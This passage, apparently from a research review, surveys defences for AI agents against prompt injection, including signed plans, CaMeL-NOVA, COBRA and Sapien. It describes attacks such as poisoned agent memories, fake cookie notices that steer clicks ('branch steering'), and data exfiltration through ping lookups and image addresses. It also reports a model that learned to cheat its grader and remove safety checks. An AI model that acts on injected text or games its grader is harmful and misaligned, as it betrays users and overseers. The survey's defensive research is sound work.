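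Rahman and Kim found that reworded forgeries fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in at least 98% of trials but Llama 3.1 8B in only 44%. They infer that more capable models are more vulnerable, but three old models are weak evidence. In the AgentLAB tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on poisoned memories less often than GPT-4o. Better models may well reject more inserted steps, but a rate of 38.8% is far too high to rely on the model's judgement alone.

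### Protecting the stored plan

Patlan and colleagues recommend memory systems that make tampering impossible, not just difficult. They don't build one, but there are at least three ways to try, and each depends on keeping a different part of the system out of the attacker's reach.

The simplest defense is to keep the plan where neither the agent nor any third party can write to it. The planner writes it once, and trusted software gives the agent the steps. This assumes that the attacker has not taken over that software or the machine it runs on.

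It also assumes that the agent has no legitimate way to change the plan after reading untrusted data. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests agents that can change their memory in this way. It assumes storage that no outsider can tamper with, so the attacker sends the agent emails and calendar invitations instead. A message might claim that a colleague's address had changed. Across five memory designs and four models, including GPT-5.4 mini, agents saved about 98% of the planted messages and later acted on about 60%. *memorywire* (2026), a standard for memory operations, acknowledges this gap and guarantees only that an agent reads back what it wrote. Agent-E revises its plan after each report from the web, so an attacker could still influence the plan through those reports even if its storage were locked.

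**Hashes and signatures.** A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing the text changes the code. If the program records the plan's hash, it can detect a later edit. This check fails if an attacker can replace both the plan and the hash, so the program should store the hash elsewhere or compute it with a secret key, which also needs protection. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a keyed stamp for an agent's configuration files. Any program running under the same user account can read the default key, so the stamp catches accidental damage, but a malicious program could forge it.

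*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of signing the plan. In the tests, one model turned a user's request into a list of requirements, and other models had to reach a decision that met them. Each list carried a task identifier and a one-off code so that an attacker couldn't substitute a signed list from another task. When a go-between altered a requirement on the way, a system running on Qwen3-8B broke the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists and in none with signed ones.

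However, the signed system stopped work in 97.9% of the altered runs and completed none of them correctly. A signature can show that the text was changed but can't restore the original. A planner that has read hostile text can also produce a bad plan that then receives a valid signature. When Chen and colleagues planted one hostile line before the signing step, the share of bad decisions with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% on Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% on Gemma 4 12B. Even an unaltered plan doesn't protect against an attacker who misleads the agent about what it is seeing.

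The program can also discard the stored plan and have the planner write it again from the user's request, either before each step or whenever a signature check fails. Rewriting the plan after a failed check would let a task continue where Chen and colleagues' system had to stop. Gong and Deng, whose PlanGuard planner also starts from the user's request, assume that the attacker can't modify it. That assumption needs some support in practice, because an attacker who can change the stored plan could also change a request stored next to it. *A2AS* (2025) proposes attaching hashes to prompts so that software can reject altered ones, which would cover the request.

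Rebuilding the plan takes an extra model call each time, and the new plan may not match the old one step for step. Rebuilding also can't recover steps that depended on data, as with the caterer's invoice. A planner restarting mid-task must also be given information about which steps are finished. If that information comes from ordinary memory, an attacker can use a FARMA-style record to make the planner skip a check.

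Rahman and Kim's own defence deals with that last problem. Trusted code, which the attacker can't alter, adds an entry to a separate log whenever a safety step actually runs. Entry i has the stamp

mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

where a is the action, x is what it was applied to, s is the step number, k is a secret key and HMAC is a standard way of computing a keyed stamp. Each stamp includes the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. If the agent proposes to skip a check, the software looks for a matching entry and runs the check if it finds none. Deleting the latest entries would only make the agent repeat some work. No forgery succeeded in 480 trials on each of three models, however the attacker worded it. The log protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it, though, so someone still has to list in advance the steps that an agent must never skip.

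## A plan with branches for screens the planner has not seen

Even a plan that nobody has tampered with can fail if its author did not foresee what the agent would encounter. This is a particular problem for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. A tool for sending email does much the same thing every time, while a click may open a menu, delete a file or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Most of these agents therefore look at the screen before every action, which exposes them to prompt injection each time.

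*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) presents CaMeL-NOVA, which applies plan-then-execute to computer use. Its planner adds branches for the screens the agent might encounter.

### How CaMeL-NOVA works

CaMeL-NOVA builds on CaMeL, the fixed-program design discussed earlier. According to Foerster and colleagues, an interpreter runs CaMeL's Python-like program, and a separate "quarantined" model, which can't change the program, reads any untrusted data the program needs. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and hand-written policies check those labels before a tool runs. For example, a policy might block an email that would send a confidential document to an unauthorised address.

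CaMeL-NOVA leaves those policies out, partly because they are hard to write for a click, whose coordinates give no clue to its effect. It has three main parts:

- The planner receives the user's request, a list of functions and general instructions from the developers. It writes the program once.
- A vision model looks at screenshots, describes them and gives the coordinates of buttons and other items.
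- The interpreter runs the program and uses the vision model's reports to choose between branches. The planner never receives those reports.

NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", the pattern that the planner's instructions tell it to follow. One of the paper's example plans uses this pattern to deal with a cookie notice:

1. The interpreter has the vision model describe the current page.
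2. Another model compares the description with a prediction in the plan, namely that a cookie notice with an accept button is visible. It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. If the answer is not OK, the interpreter moves on to the rest of the plan.
4. If the answer is OK, the interpreter works through four descriptions of the button, such as an "I agree" button or a button for dismissing the notice. For each one, the vision model searches the screenshot. If it finds nothing, a second function searches the text of the page's elements.
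5. When a search returns coordinates, the interpreter clicks there. Unless the click has clearly failed, it ignores the remaining descriptions.

The planner wrote all of this without knowing whether there would be a cookie notice. In a longer plan for finding a database online, GPT-5 included the routine at the start, on the search results page and on the site it expected to reach.

### What foresight costs

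That longer plan was for the request "Browse the natural products database." The browser was already open at drugs.com, where natural products are a category of drugs a few clicks away. The planner had none of this information. Without firm instructions to stay on the open site, it was likely to search the web for some other database that appeared in its training data. Foerster and colleagues added such instructions, along with routines for cookie notices and failed clicks, which makes them co-authors of every plan.

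They also measured how much longer the plans became. The table gives averages for CaMeL on AgentDojo, where agents use a fixed set of named tools, and for two versions of the system on computer tasks. The basic version lacks the NOVA instructions and the function that checks predictions.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer tasks, basic version | Computer tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
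| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The harder tasks account for some of the growth, but most of the extra branches appeared when the developers told the planner to check its assumptions and prepare fallbacks. About half the steps in a plan are fallbacks that a given run never uses. Still, they helped CaMeL-NOVA solve 35 of 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, while the basic version solved 11.

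### How many tasks it completes

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. They report that it retained "up to 57%" of the performance of frontier models. To get this figure, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary agent, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps, and it solved 109 tasks. They then gave CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as its vision model, up to five attempts at each of those 109 tasks, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

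CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 of the 109 tasks on the first attempt, 46 within two attempts, 57 within three and 62 within five. It therefore retained 28% of Claude's performance with one attempt per task, 57% with five and about 73% with 20. If every attempt at every task had the same 28% chance of success, five attempts would solve about 81% of the tasks, so the planner evidently fails repeatedly on some of them.

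Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. The benchmark does this by checking the result, and a user could do the same for a spreadsheet, but a failed attempt at sending a payment or an email may not be reversible. With a limit of 15 steps, Claude scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps, so the 109 tasks probably leave out many longer tasks.

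The claim that CaMeL-NOVA improves small open models by up to 19% has a similar weakness, because it compares three attempts by CaMeL-NOVA with one by UI-TARS, a small model trained for computer use. Of the 339 tasks that the benchmark could score automatically, UI-TARS alone solved 60. CaMeL-NOVA, with UI-TARS as its vision model, solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts.

Two other groups have since tested the system and got lower scores. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 400 WebArena tasks, and it completed 13.17% of runs, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), it completed 8.3% of 36 OSWorld tasks, compared with 58.3% for an unprotected agent. It scored the same with a newer planner, GPT-5.6 Luna, as with the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Both groups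 were promoting rival designs and may not have tuned CaMeL-NOVA as carefully as its developers did. Still, their results suggest that the plans are too rigid for many tasks when the agent gets only one attempt.

### Showing the planner part of the screen

The rival designs give the planner the parts of the screen that an attacker can't write to. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted content with labelled placeholders, and the agent works step by step on what remains. It can query an isolated model about the content behind a placeholder, but the model can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or an option from a list. Choudhary and colleagues also mask the screen, and their planner writes a short program for one action at a time. Their agent completed 53.55% of runs, almost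 as many as the unprotected agent.

With masking, security depends on whoever labels the screen. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their labelling rules by hand and assumed they covered everything an attacker could write. Automatic labelling is less certain. When Seip and colleagues had two models label web pages using the method that Nikolić and colleagues proposed, the models left 37% and 44% of the untrusted free-text items visible. Seip and colleagues' own method left none visible, but it also hid more than half of the trusted items.

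### Branch steering

CaMeL-NOVA prevents an attacker from adding actions to the plan. But the attacker can still influence the vision model's output, which determines which branch the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Unlike plan injection, it leaves the plan intact and makes the agent follow a harmful path that the plan already allows.

The cookie routine is an obvious target. In one demonstration, an advertisement on a legitimate page imitated a cookie notice. The vision model misidentified the imitation as real, and the interpreter, following the plan, clicked on it, which took the agent to the attacker's website. The attack always worked when the plan's cookie routine closely resembled the standard one, but it sometimes failed when the plan searched only for genuine buttons.

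Control-flow integrity does not prevent this. Let P again be the set of trajectories that the plan allows, and let U be the set whose effects the user has authorised, including harmless failures. Let t(x) be the trajectory that results when an attacker puts content x on the screen. Then:

control-flow integrity: t(x) ∈ P for every x

data-flow integrity: t(x) ∈ U for every x

Control-flow integrity would be enough if every trajectory in P were also in U. But an instruction such as "click wherever the vision model finds the accept button" allows a click anywhere on the screen, and some of those clicks have effects the user never authorised. Branch steering pushes the agent into trajectories that are in P but not in U.

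Each branch that makes the plan less rigid also gives an attacker another permitted path. If the plan had no routine for cookie notices, the agent would get stuck at a genuine one, but an attacker would also have no routine to trigger with a fake one. Routines that appear in nearly every plan are especially useful to an attacker, who can prepare for them without knowing the user's task.

The plan still limits the damage. To divert a bank transfer, an attacker would need a user whose task already involved a transfer. The attacker would also have to mislead the vision model at least twice, and consistently, for example about the recipient and the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker would need a plan that already reads something and then sends something.

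An attacker can also misdirect a click without changing which branch the program takes. Choudhary and colleagues asked CaMeL-NOVA to upvote a forum post. In four of five runs, hostile content on the page made the vision model return the location of another post's downvote button. They do not count this as branch steering, because the program followed its intended branch, but it is still a failure of data-flow integrity.

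Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false reports with additional models. One check compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and another had a different model also examine the screenshot. They tested each against a different version of the fake cookie notice. The first check caught six of ten attacks but raised false alarms on four of 17 ordinary tasks, while the second caught five of ten and raised false alarms on three of 17. An image optimised to mislead the vision model got past even a strict version.

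### COBRA: limits attached to each branch

COBRA does not try to make the vision model reliable. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, published it in October 2026. It decides in advance what the agent may do on each branch, so that a false report can cause only limited harm. A run goes as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request and any descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If the task needs a security-critical value that no trusted source supplies, it asks the user.
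2. It writes a branching program, and ordinary code extracts the branches.
3. A further model call, which also receives only trusted information, attaches limits to each branch. They cover the websites the agent may contact, the operations it may perform and the values it may send.
4. The interpreter runs the program. The vision model must answer in a form that the plan specifies, such as a number or a date, or report that the information is not visible.
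5. When the interpreter enters a branch, it activates that branch's limits and keeps those of any branch around it. Permissions granted for a branch expire when the branch ends.
6. Software between the agent and the network checks every web request and tool call against the active limits.

COBRA checks web requests because the same kind of click can have different effects. Clicks on "approve" and "preview" may look alike to the agent, but they normally send different requests. If the active branch permits a price of $40 in a certain field, COBRA blocks a request with $80 in that field, regardless of the vision model's output.

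COBRA's questions to the user work similarly. In one test, the user asked the agent to send an order to the saved delivery address. An attacker could have altered the saved record, so COBRA asked the user for the address. When the request named Warehouse 4 in Rotterdam, COBRA used that address. It asked the user in 20 of the 22 cases where the request lacked a necessary value, and in none of the 11 where the request was complete.

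Seip and colleagues warn that users who receive repeated security prompts start approving them without looking. COBRA asks its questions only during planning, so content on a web page can't trigger more of them later. But the user's answer has to contain the missing value. COBRA completed 10 of 11 attack-free follow-up runs in which a simulated user supplied that value. When the simulated user told it to rely on the saved record instead, it stopped safely every time without completing the task.

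### How COBRA performed

Zingrillo and colleagues also built STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks and 199 attack cases in areas such as bank transfers, warehouse orders and medication doses. They could run only 74 of the attack cases on agents without COBRA's features. Of those 74 attacks, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against a step-by-step agent and 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of clean-task utility (success on tasks with no attack). Its limits blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 attack-free cases.

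The same team designed the benchmark and the defence, and four of COBRA's five authors had also worked on CaMeL-NOVA. The team sorted the attacks into nine groups, each aimed at one of COBRA's protections. When they switched off the relevant protection, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that each protection stops the attacks aimed at it, but an outsider might look for attacks that none of the protections covers.

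The 87.8% figure is also not an estimate of how often attacks on CaMeL-NOVA succeed in general. Seip and colleagues recorded no successful attack on it in 185 tasks, including 78 in which an attacker replaced a value the agent needed. But CaMeL-NOVA completed fewer than a third of those 78 tasks, so it may often have failed before it could do any harm. In STEER-Bench, attacks succeeded in 89% of the nine cases that tried to introduce an action from outside the plan, which is puzzling because CaMeL-NOVA is built to prevent this. The benchmark records whether the harmful outcome occurred, so the attacks may have reached it through actions already in the plan.

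COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks, which were less tailored to it. Its protection depends heavily on having an approved description of each website's operations. Without one, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On 19 attacks from the WASP benchmark, this restriction stopped the five that used another site, but all 14 that misused the site the agent was already using succeeded. One of the 14 tried to create an access key on GitLab when the user had asked only for a comment. With site descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19.

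Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks. The site's owner and the user would still have to review the drafts. The model can also get the limits wrong. In 30 cases that the researchers had annotated by hand, it wrote correct limits for 28, limits that were too strict for one, and limits that were too loose for the other.

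Planning without seeing the screen remains difficult for COBRA. On 361 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, it completed 38.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 as both planner and vision model, while the same model working step by step completed 51.0%. With GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS as vision model, COBRA completed 36.8%, compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS alone. The paper reports that COBRA completed 36 of 86 shared tasks and CaMeL-NOVA completed 22. But the 22 matches CaMeL-NOVA's total from three attempts, while COBRA had five and could use additional tools.

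Merging five candidate plans into one program replaced some repeated attempts. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105. The merged program has more alternative routes, so the limits attached to each branch matter more.

### What COBRA cannot check

COBRA can check only what appears in a web request or tool call. If a checkout request lists the items but not the total, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement may display a false one. It also can't check the meaning of free text, so it would treat an offensive comment and a polite one alike if both went to the right place. A compromised tool server can accept a correct call and secretly do something else. Some programs, such as an email client that uses its own protocol or a desktop application that writes directly to disk, bypass the checks.

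Even when COBRA can inspect a request, it does not determine whether the agent should be on that branch. Suppose a user authorises a purchase only if an item is in stock, and a false notice causes the vision model to report that it is. The purchase could then satisfy every limit on the branch. The planner is supposed to ask the user when a condition like this depends on untrusted content, but Zingrillo and colleagues did not show that it does so reliably.

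Like PlanGuard, COBRA does not count operations. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a planned fallback could pay again within the same limits. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test for it.

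## A model that writes a rule for which action sequences are allowed

In CaMeL-NOVA and COBRA, a program fixed in advance determines every step. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues at Google presented in October 2026, lets the agent choose its own steps within a rule. A model writes the rule for each request, and software blocks any tool call that would break it. Because one rule can allow many action sequences, the agent can adapt to what it finds without anyone having written a branch for it.

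Tsai and Bagdasarian, who also co-authored Sapien, had already tried a simpler version of the idea in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). In their system, Conseca, a model also writes a rule for each request, reading only trusted information. Conseca's rules limit individual calls, such as which addresses the agent may email, but can't depend on what the agent has already done.

### The rule language

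Sapien's language extends regular expressions, a notation programmers use to describe patterns in text. Its patterns consist of tool calls instead of letters.

- *Sequence*: `read_inbox . send_email` means that the agent must read the inbox before it sends an email.
- *Choice*: `read_inbox + read_calendar` allows one or the other.
- *Repetition*: `search_web*` allows any number of searches, including none.
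- *Interleaving*: `(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)` lets the agent mix the steps of two jobs, as long as each job keeps its own order.
- *Conditions on earlier results*: the sign `@` saves a call's arguments and result under a name. A short Python function can then compare a later argument with them.
- *Gaps*: `defer` marks a part of the rule that the model will write during the run, once the agent has fetched the necessary information.
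- *Questions to a judge*: a condition can put a yes-or-no question to another model when ordinary code can't decide it.

Interleaving keeps the rules short. The example above covers six possible orders, and two jobs of five steps each would have 252.

The rule-writing model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and some worked examples. It drafts a rule with an explanation, then corrects the draft in a second pass using a checklist. One item on the checklist is whether the rule permits the read-only tools the task needs. Sapien shows the finished rule to the agent so the agent can plan with it in mind. When Sapien refuses a call, it reports to the agent which argument failed which condition.

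### Paying the Acme invoice

For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a rule could look like this (the tool names and the amounts below are illustrative):

`list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_acme_invoice))`

The function `on_acme_invoice` compares the proposed amount with the Acme entry in the saved list. Here is how the software would treat six calls in a row:

| Proposed call | Decision |
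|---|---|
| 1. Pay Acme $120 | Refused, because the agent has not read the invoices |
| 2. List invoices | Allowed, and the list shows Acme at $120 and Birch at $90 |
| 3. Pay Birch $90 | Refused, because the vendor must be Acme |
| 4. Pay Acme $1,200 | Refused, because the amount is not on Acme's invoice |
| 5. Pay Acme $120 | Allowed |
| 6. Pay Acme $120 | Refused, because the rule contains only one payment |

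The last refusal prevents the duplicate payment that PlanGuard and COBRA could let through. The rule still depends on the invoice list, so if an outsider can submit a $1,200 invoice in Acme's name, the agent may pay it.

Sapien sometimes can't tell which part of a rule a call belongs to. Suppose the agent has to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and also answer a question from Bob. Both jobs begin with an email search, and the rule does not fix the search terms. If the agent searches for "Bob" and then "Acme", each search could belong to either job. So Sapien tracks a set of pairs (q, ρ), where q is a position in the rule and ρ records which results Sapien has saved under which names. When the agent proposes to forward a message, Sapien drops any pair in which that message did not come from the search saved for the invoice. It refuses a call only if no remaining pair allows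 it.

### Filling gaps during the run

The request "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob" does not name the tasks, so Sapien's first rule allows only one call, to fetch that page, and leaves a gap after it. Once the agent has the page, the rule-writing model reads it and fills the gap. In Tiffany and colleagues' example, the tasks are to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to email Alice a summary of a file. The new rule allows at most two actions that change anything, both with fixed recipients. Without gaps, the first rule would have had to allow every tool after the fetch.

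Filling a gap exposes the rule writer to outside text. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has delegated the task to the page, so its text counts as part of the request. They add that someone who can edit the list doesn't need a prompt injection, because they can add a malicious task directly. This is convincing for a list that only Bob can edit, but less convincing for a request like "follow the instructions in this notice", because the user may not know who can change the notice.

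The judge model is also exposed to attack, but a wrong answer from it does less damage because its answers can only narrow what the rule allows. For a rule about emailing Alice a summary, the judge receives the source file and the draft email and checks whether the email faithfully summarises the file. If an attacker fools it, the agent can still send only one email, and only to Alice.

### A test that assumes the agent is hijacked

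Tiffany and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the agent, and ask whether the rule leaves any route to the attacker's goal. They also assume that the judge always gives the answer the attacker wants, and that a gap filled from attacker-controlled text allows everything. The rule writer is the only part they assume behaves honestly, as long as its input is clean. Most security tests instead plant an injection and count how often the agent obeys, so the result depends partly on the model's resistance.

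They decide each case as follows:

1. If the rule forbids a tool that the attack can't do without, the attack fails.
2. If the rule admits the benchmark's own example of the attack, the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise Gemini 3.8 Flash receives the rule and the goal and searches for a way through.
4. The researchers settle any remaining cases by hand.

The researchers paired every AgentDojo user task with every attack goal in the same suite, which gave 949 attacks. They also used Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks involving 32 applications. Toolathlon has no attacks, so they wrote 212, aimed at tools and data that the user's task needs. They compared Sapien with an allowlist that the same model wrote for the same request. The table shows the share of attacks that each made impossible. Because of the cost, they ran all four models on only 20 Toolathlon tasks, with 40 attacks.

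| Model | AgentDojo: allowlist | AgentDojo: Sapien | 20 Toolathlon tasks: allowlist | 20 Toolathlon tasks: Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

Across all 212 Toolathlon attacks, the allowlist blocked 32.4% and Sapien blocked 64.6% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Allowlists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. Conditions on the order and arguments of tool calls matter much more when the attacker can use the task's own tools.

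Attacks would probably succeed less often in practice than these figures imply, because a real agent would resist some of them. But a better attacker might find routes that Gemini and the researchers missed. The differences between models on the 20 tasks are rough, since the gap between 62.5% and 85% is nine attacks.

Tiffany and colleagues also left the hardest tool to control out of the Toolathlon test by barring every agent from running arbitrary Python code. They required Sapien's rules to name the terminal commands they allowed. A condition on an argument can check a payee, but it can't determine what an arbitrary program will do. Even a named command can be risky. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, which let the agent run the network command `ping` without asking the user. Injected text made the agent read secret keys and send them out inside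 the address that `ping` looks up. Coding agents depend on tools like these, so Sapien would probably protect them less well.

### The cost in completed tasks and time

Sapien reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly. On AgentDojo, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a rule, while with the allowlist they completed at most two fewer. On the full Toolathlon set, the agent's success rate with Sapien was within 4% of its unrestricted rate. On the 20-task subset, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

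The delay is more noticeable. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without. Writing the rule took 148 of the 679 seconds, but the agent then needed about a fifth fewer model calls on tasks it completed both with and without Sapien. Tiffany and colleagues think this is because the rule works as a guide to the expected steps. AgentDojo's tasks are too short for this to help. They took 66 to 144 seconds on average with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without.

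How well agents recovered from a refusal depended on the task. On Toolathlon, Sapien refused about two calls per task, and the agent recovered from 84% of the refusals within one retry. Refusals were rare on AgentDojo, with 54 in 388 runs, but the agent followed only 17 of them with an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals blocked the action the user had asked for, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to do it.

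### Rules that were too rigid

The model writes the rule without seeing the data, so the rule is sometimes wrong. For one AgentDojo task, the rule required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". Another request mentioned a "standing order" for rent that the bank's records listed as a one-time payment, and the judge took the phrase literally and rejected the update. Some rules left out a tool that the agent needed to look something up.

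Giving the writer more information would prevent some of these mistakes. Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers supply data that the developers consider safe, whereas Sapien's writer gets no such data. If the writer has a company's email addresses, it can limit emails to myteam@work.com instead of allowing any address at work.com. But Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, and their prototype also treated file and folder names as safe.

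A simpler rule can be just as rigid. One AgentDojo request asked the agent to work through a to-do list in an email. The model writing the allowlist withheld the email-sending tool because an attacker might use it to steal data. The list called for a reply, so the task failed. Sapien filled the gap in its rule with permission to email only the sender. A more precise language can therefore block fewer legitimate actions and also allow fewer harmful ones.

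### Rules that were too permissive

Tiffany and colleagues attribute 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon, and 1.8% of those on AgentDojo, to rules that were looser than they needed to be. Many of the Toolathlon rules named a folder or a code repository instead of the exact file, so an attacker could change other files there. One AgentDojo rule specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted.

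Unrestricted use of read-only tools accounted for another 16.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. The writer often left these tools open because it couldn't predict what the agent would need to look up, and one of the attack goals was to make the agent visit a particular web address. Visiting an address can leak data, because the data can be included in the address itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which injected text made the app load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's conversations in the image's address.

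A vague request can lead to a loose rule. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an inbox with messages from two people called Bob, where "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. They did not measure how often vague requests lead to loose rules.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured a similar problem in Progent, whose model-written rules constrain calls one at a time. In *NOMOS*, they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a small open-weight model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that still worked, 12 were on two requests to pay a bill, neither of which gave the recipient's account number. A rule written from such a request can't name the right account, so Progent allowed payments to the attacker's account. Their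 own system allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. It stopped these attacks, but in one of the two tasks it also refused the legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

An example in Conseca shows how a single rule can be both too loose and too strict. A user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, and the model writes a rule that requires the recipient's address to contain "@work.com" and the subject to contain "urgent". As printed, the pattern would also accept eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. The rule would also block a reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down".

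### Harm that a rule about sequences can't detect

Another kind of attack, which Tiffany and colleagues call semantic, made up 82.1% of the attacks that got past Sapien on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a summary file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to "strong hire". An agent that hasn't been attacked makes the same calls in the same order and writes to the same file, so only the text differs.

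The test assumed that attackers always fool the judge model. In practice, the judge might catch some of these changes, but it couldn't catch all of them. For one AgentDojo goal, the agent only has to include a certain sentence in its final answer, which involves no tool call. That goal accounts for 36% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. The semantic category also includes gaps filled from attacker-controlled text, where the problem is who wrote the instructions rather than what the agent wrote.

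### Using one model to restrain another

Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that it "may seem circular" to have a model set the bounds if a model can't be trusted to act within them. They reply that the rule writer is isolated, which keeps attackers away from it, and that it does one well-defined translation instead of dozens of steps, so it has less opportunity to drift from the task.

The first reply is a good answer to prompt injection, and the hijack test supports it, since the rules held however the agent behaved. But Sapien's threat model also includes an attacker who has altered the agent model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), while assuming that the rule writer is "properly trained and uncompromised". In every experiment, the same model wrote the rules and acted as the agent, so if an attacker had altered it, the altered model would have written the rules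 too. A deployer worried about this would need a separate model to write the rules, a setup that Tiffany and colleagues did not test.

Isolation also doesn't prevent misunderstandings that the rule-writing model and the agent share, which can arise without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out" an old project folder, meaning to have the files archived. If the model takes this to mean deletion, it will write a rule that permits deletion. The same model, acting as the agent, will then delete the files, and Sapien won't refuse because the rule allows it.

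Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for errors that two models share. Applied to this case, let w be the chance that the writer makes a certain mistake, a the chance that the agent does, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then

P(both) = wa + ρ√(w(1 − w)a(1 − a))

If the writer and the agent each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, both make it 1% of the time. If they always make it together, both make it 10% of the time. An attacker who controls the agent will exploit any mistake in the rule, so the chance of failure is then the chance that the writer made one. Using a different model as the writer therefore helps mainly with accidental errors.

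It may not help much even there. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With 10% error rates, the formula gives shared error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%. In the data, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs had the higher rate.

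Other studies disagree about how much the developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. All three studies had models answer questions or judge answers, not write rules, so they give only a rough idea of what would happen with Sapien. Two copies of the same model would probably share more mistakes than any of these pairs.

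A model can also pick up a harmful aim from training rather than from anything it reads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained one copy of OpenAI's o3-mini with a weak grader that it learned to cheat, and another with a strong grader. They gave both copies chances to make a system more efficient by removing safety checks. As training went on, the copy that cheated did this more often and the other copy less often. A model with such a tendency would presumably also show it when writing rules, even if its input contained nothing harmful. It could also pass information to the agent, because Sapien shows the agent the writer's explanation. The researchers deliberately produced a cheating model, so the experiment shows that this could happen, not that current rule writers do it.

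### Checking the rules before using them

Ordinary code can detect some faults in a rule without knowing what the user wanted. Yu and colleagues had a model turn two companies' written policies into rules, then used code to check the rules against the tools' specifications. The code repaired or rejected 37% of 79 draft rules for an airline and 13% of 53 for a shop. One draft required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. Others relied on arguments that their tools do not have, like the misspelled argument in Sapien's rule. A leading commercial model made the same kind of mistake in six of 91 drafts, so the check is still needed with a better model.

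Yu and colleagues also replayed recorded conversations to see which calls each rule would have refused. In their development set, one rule refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs where the agent had done its job properly. Sapien can't easily run this check, because it writes a new rule for each request and has no record of earlier runs to replay.

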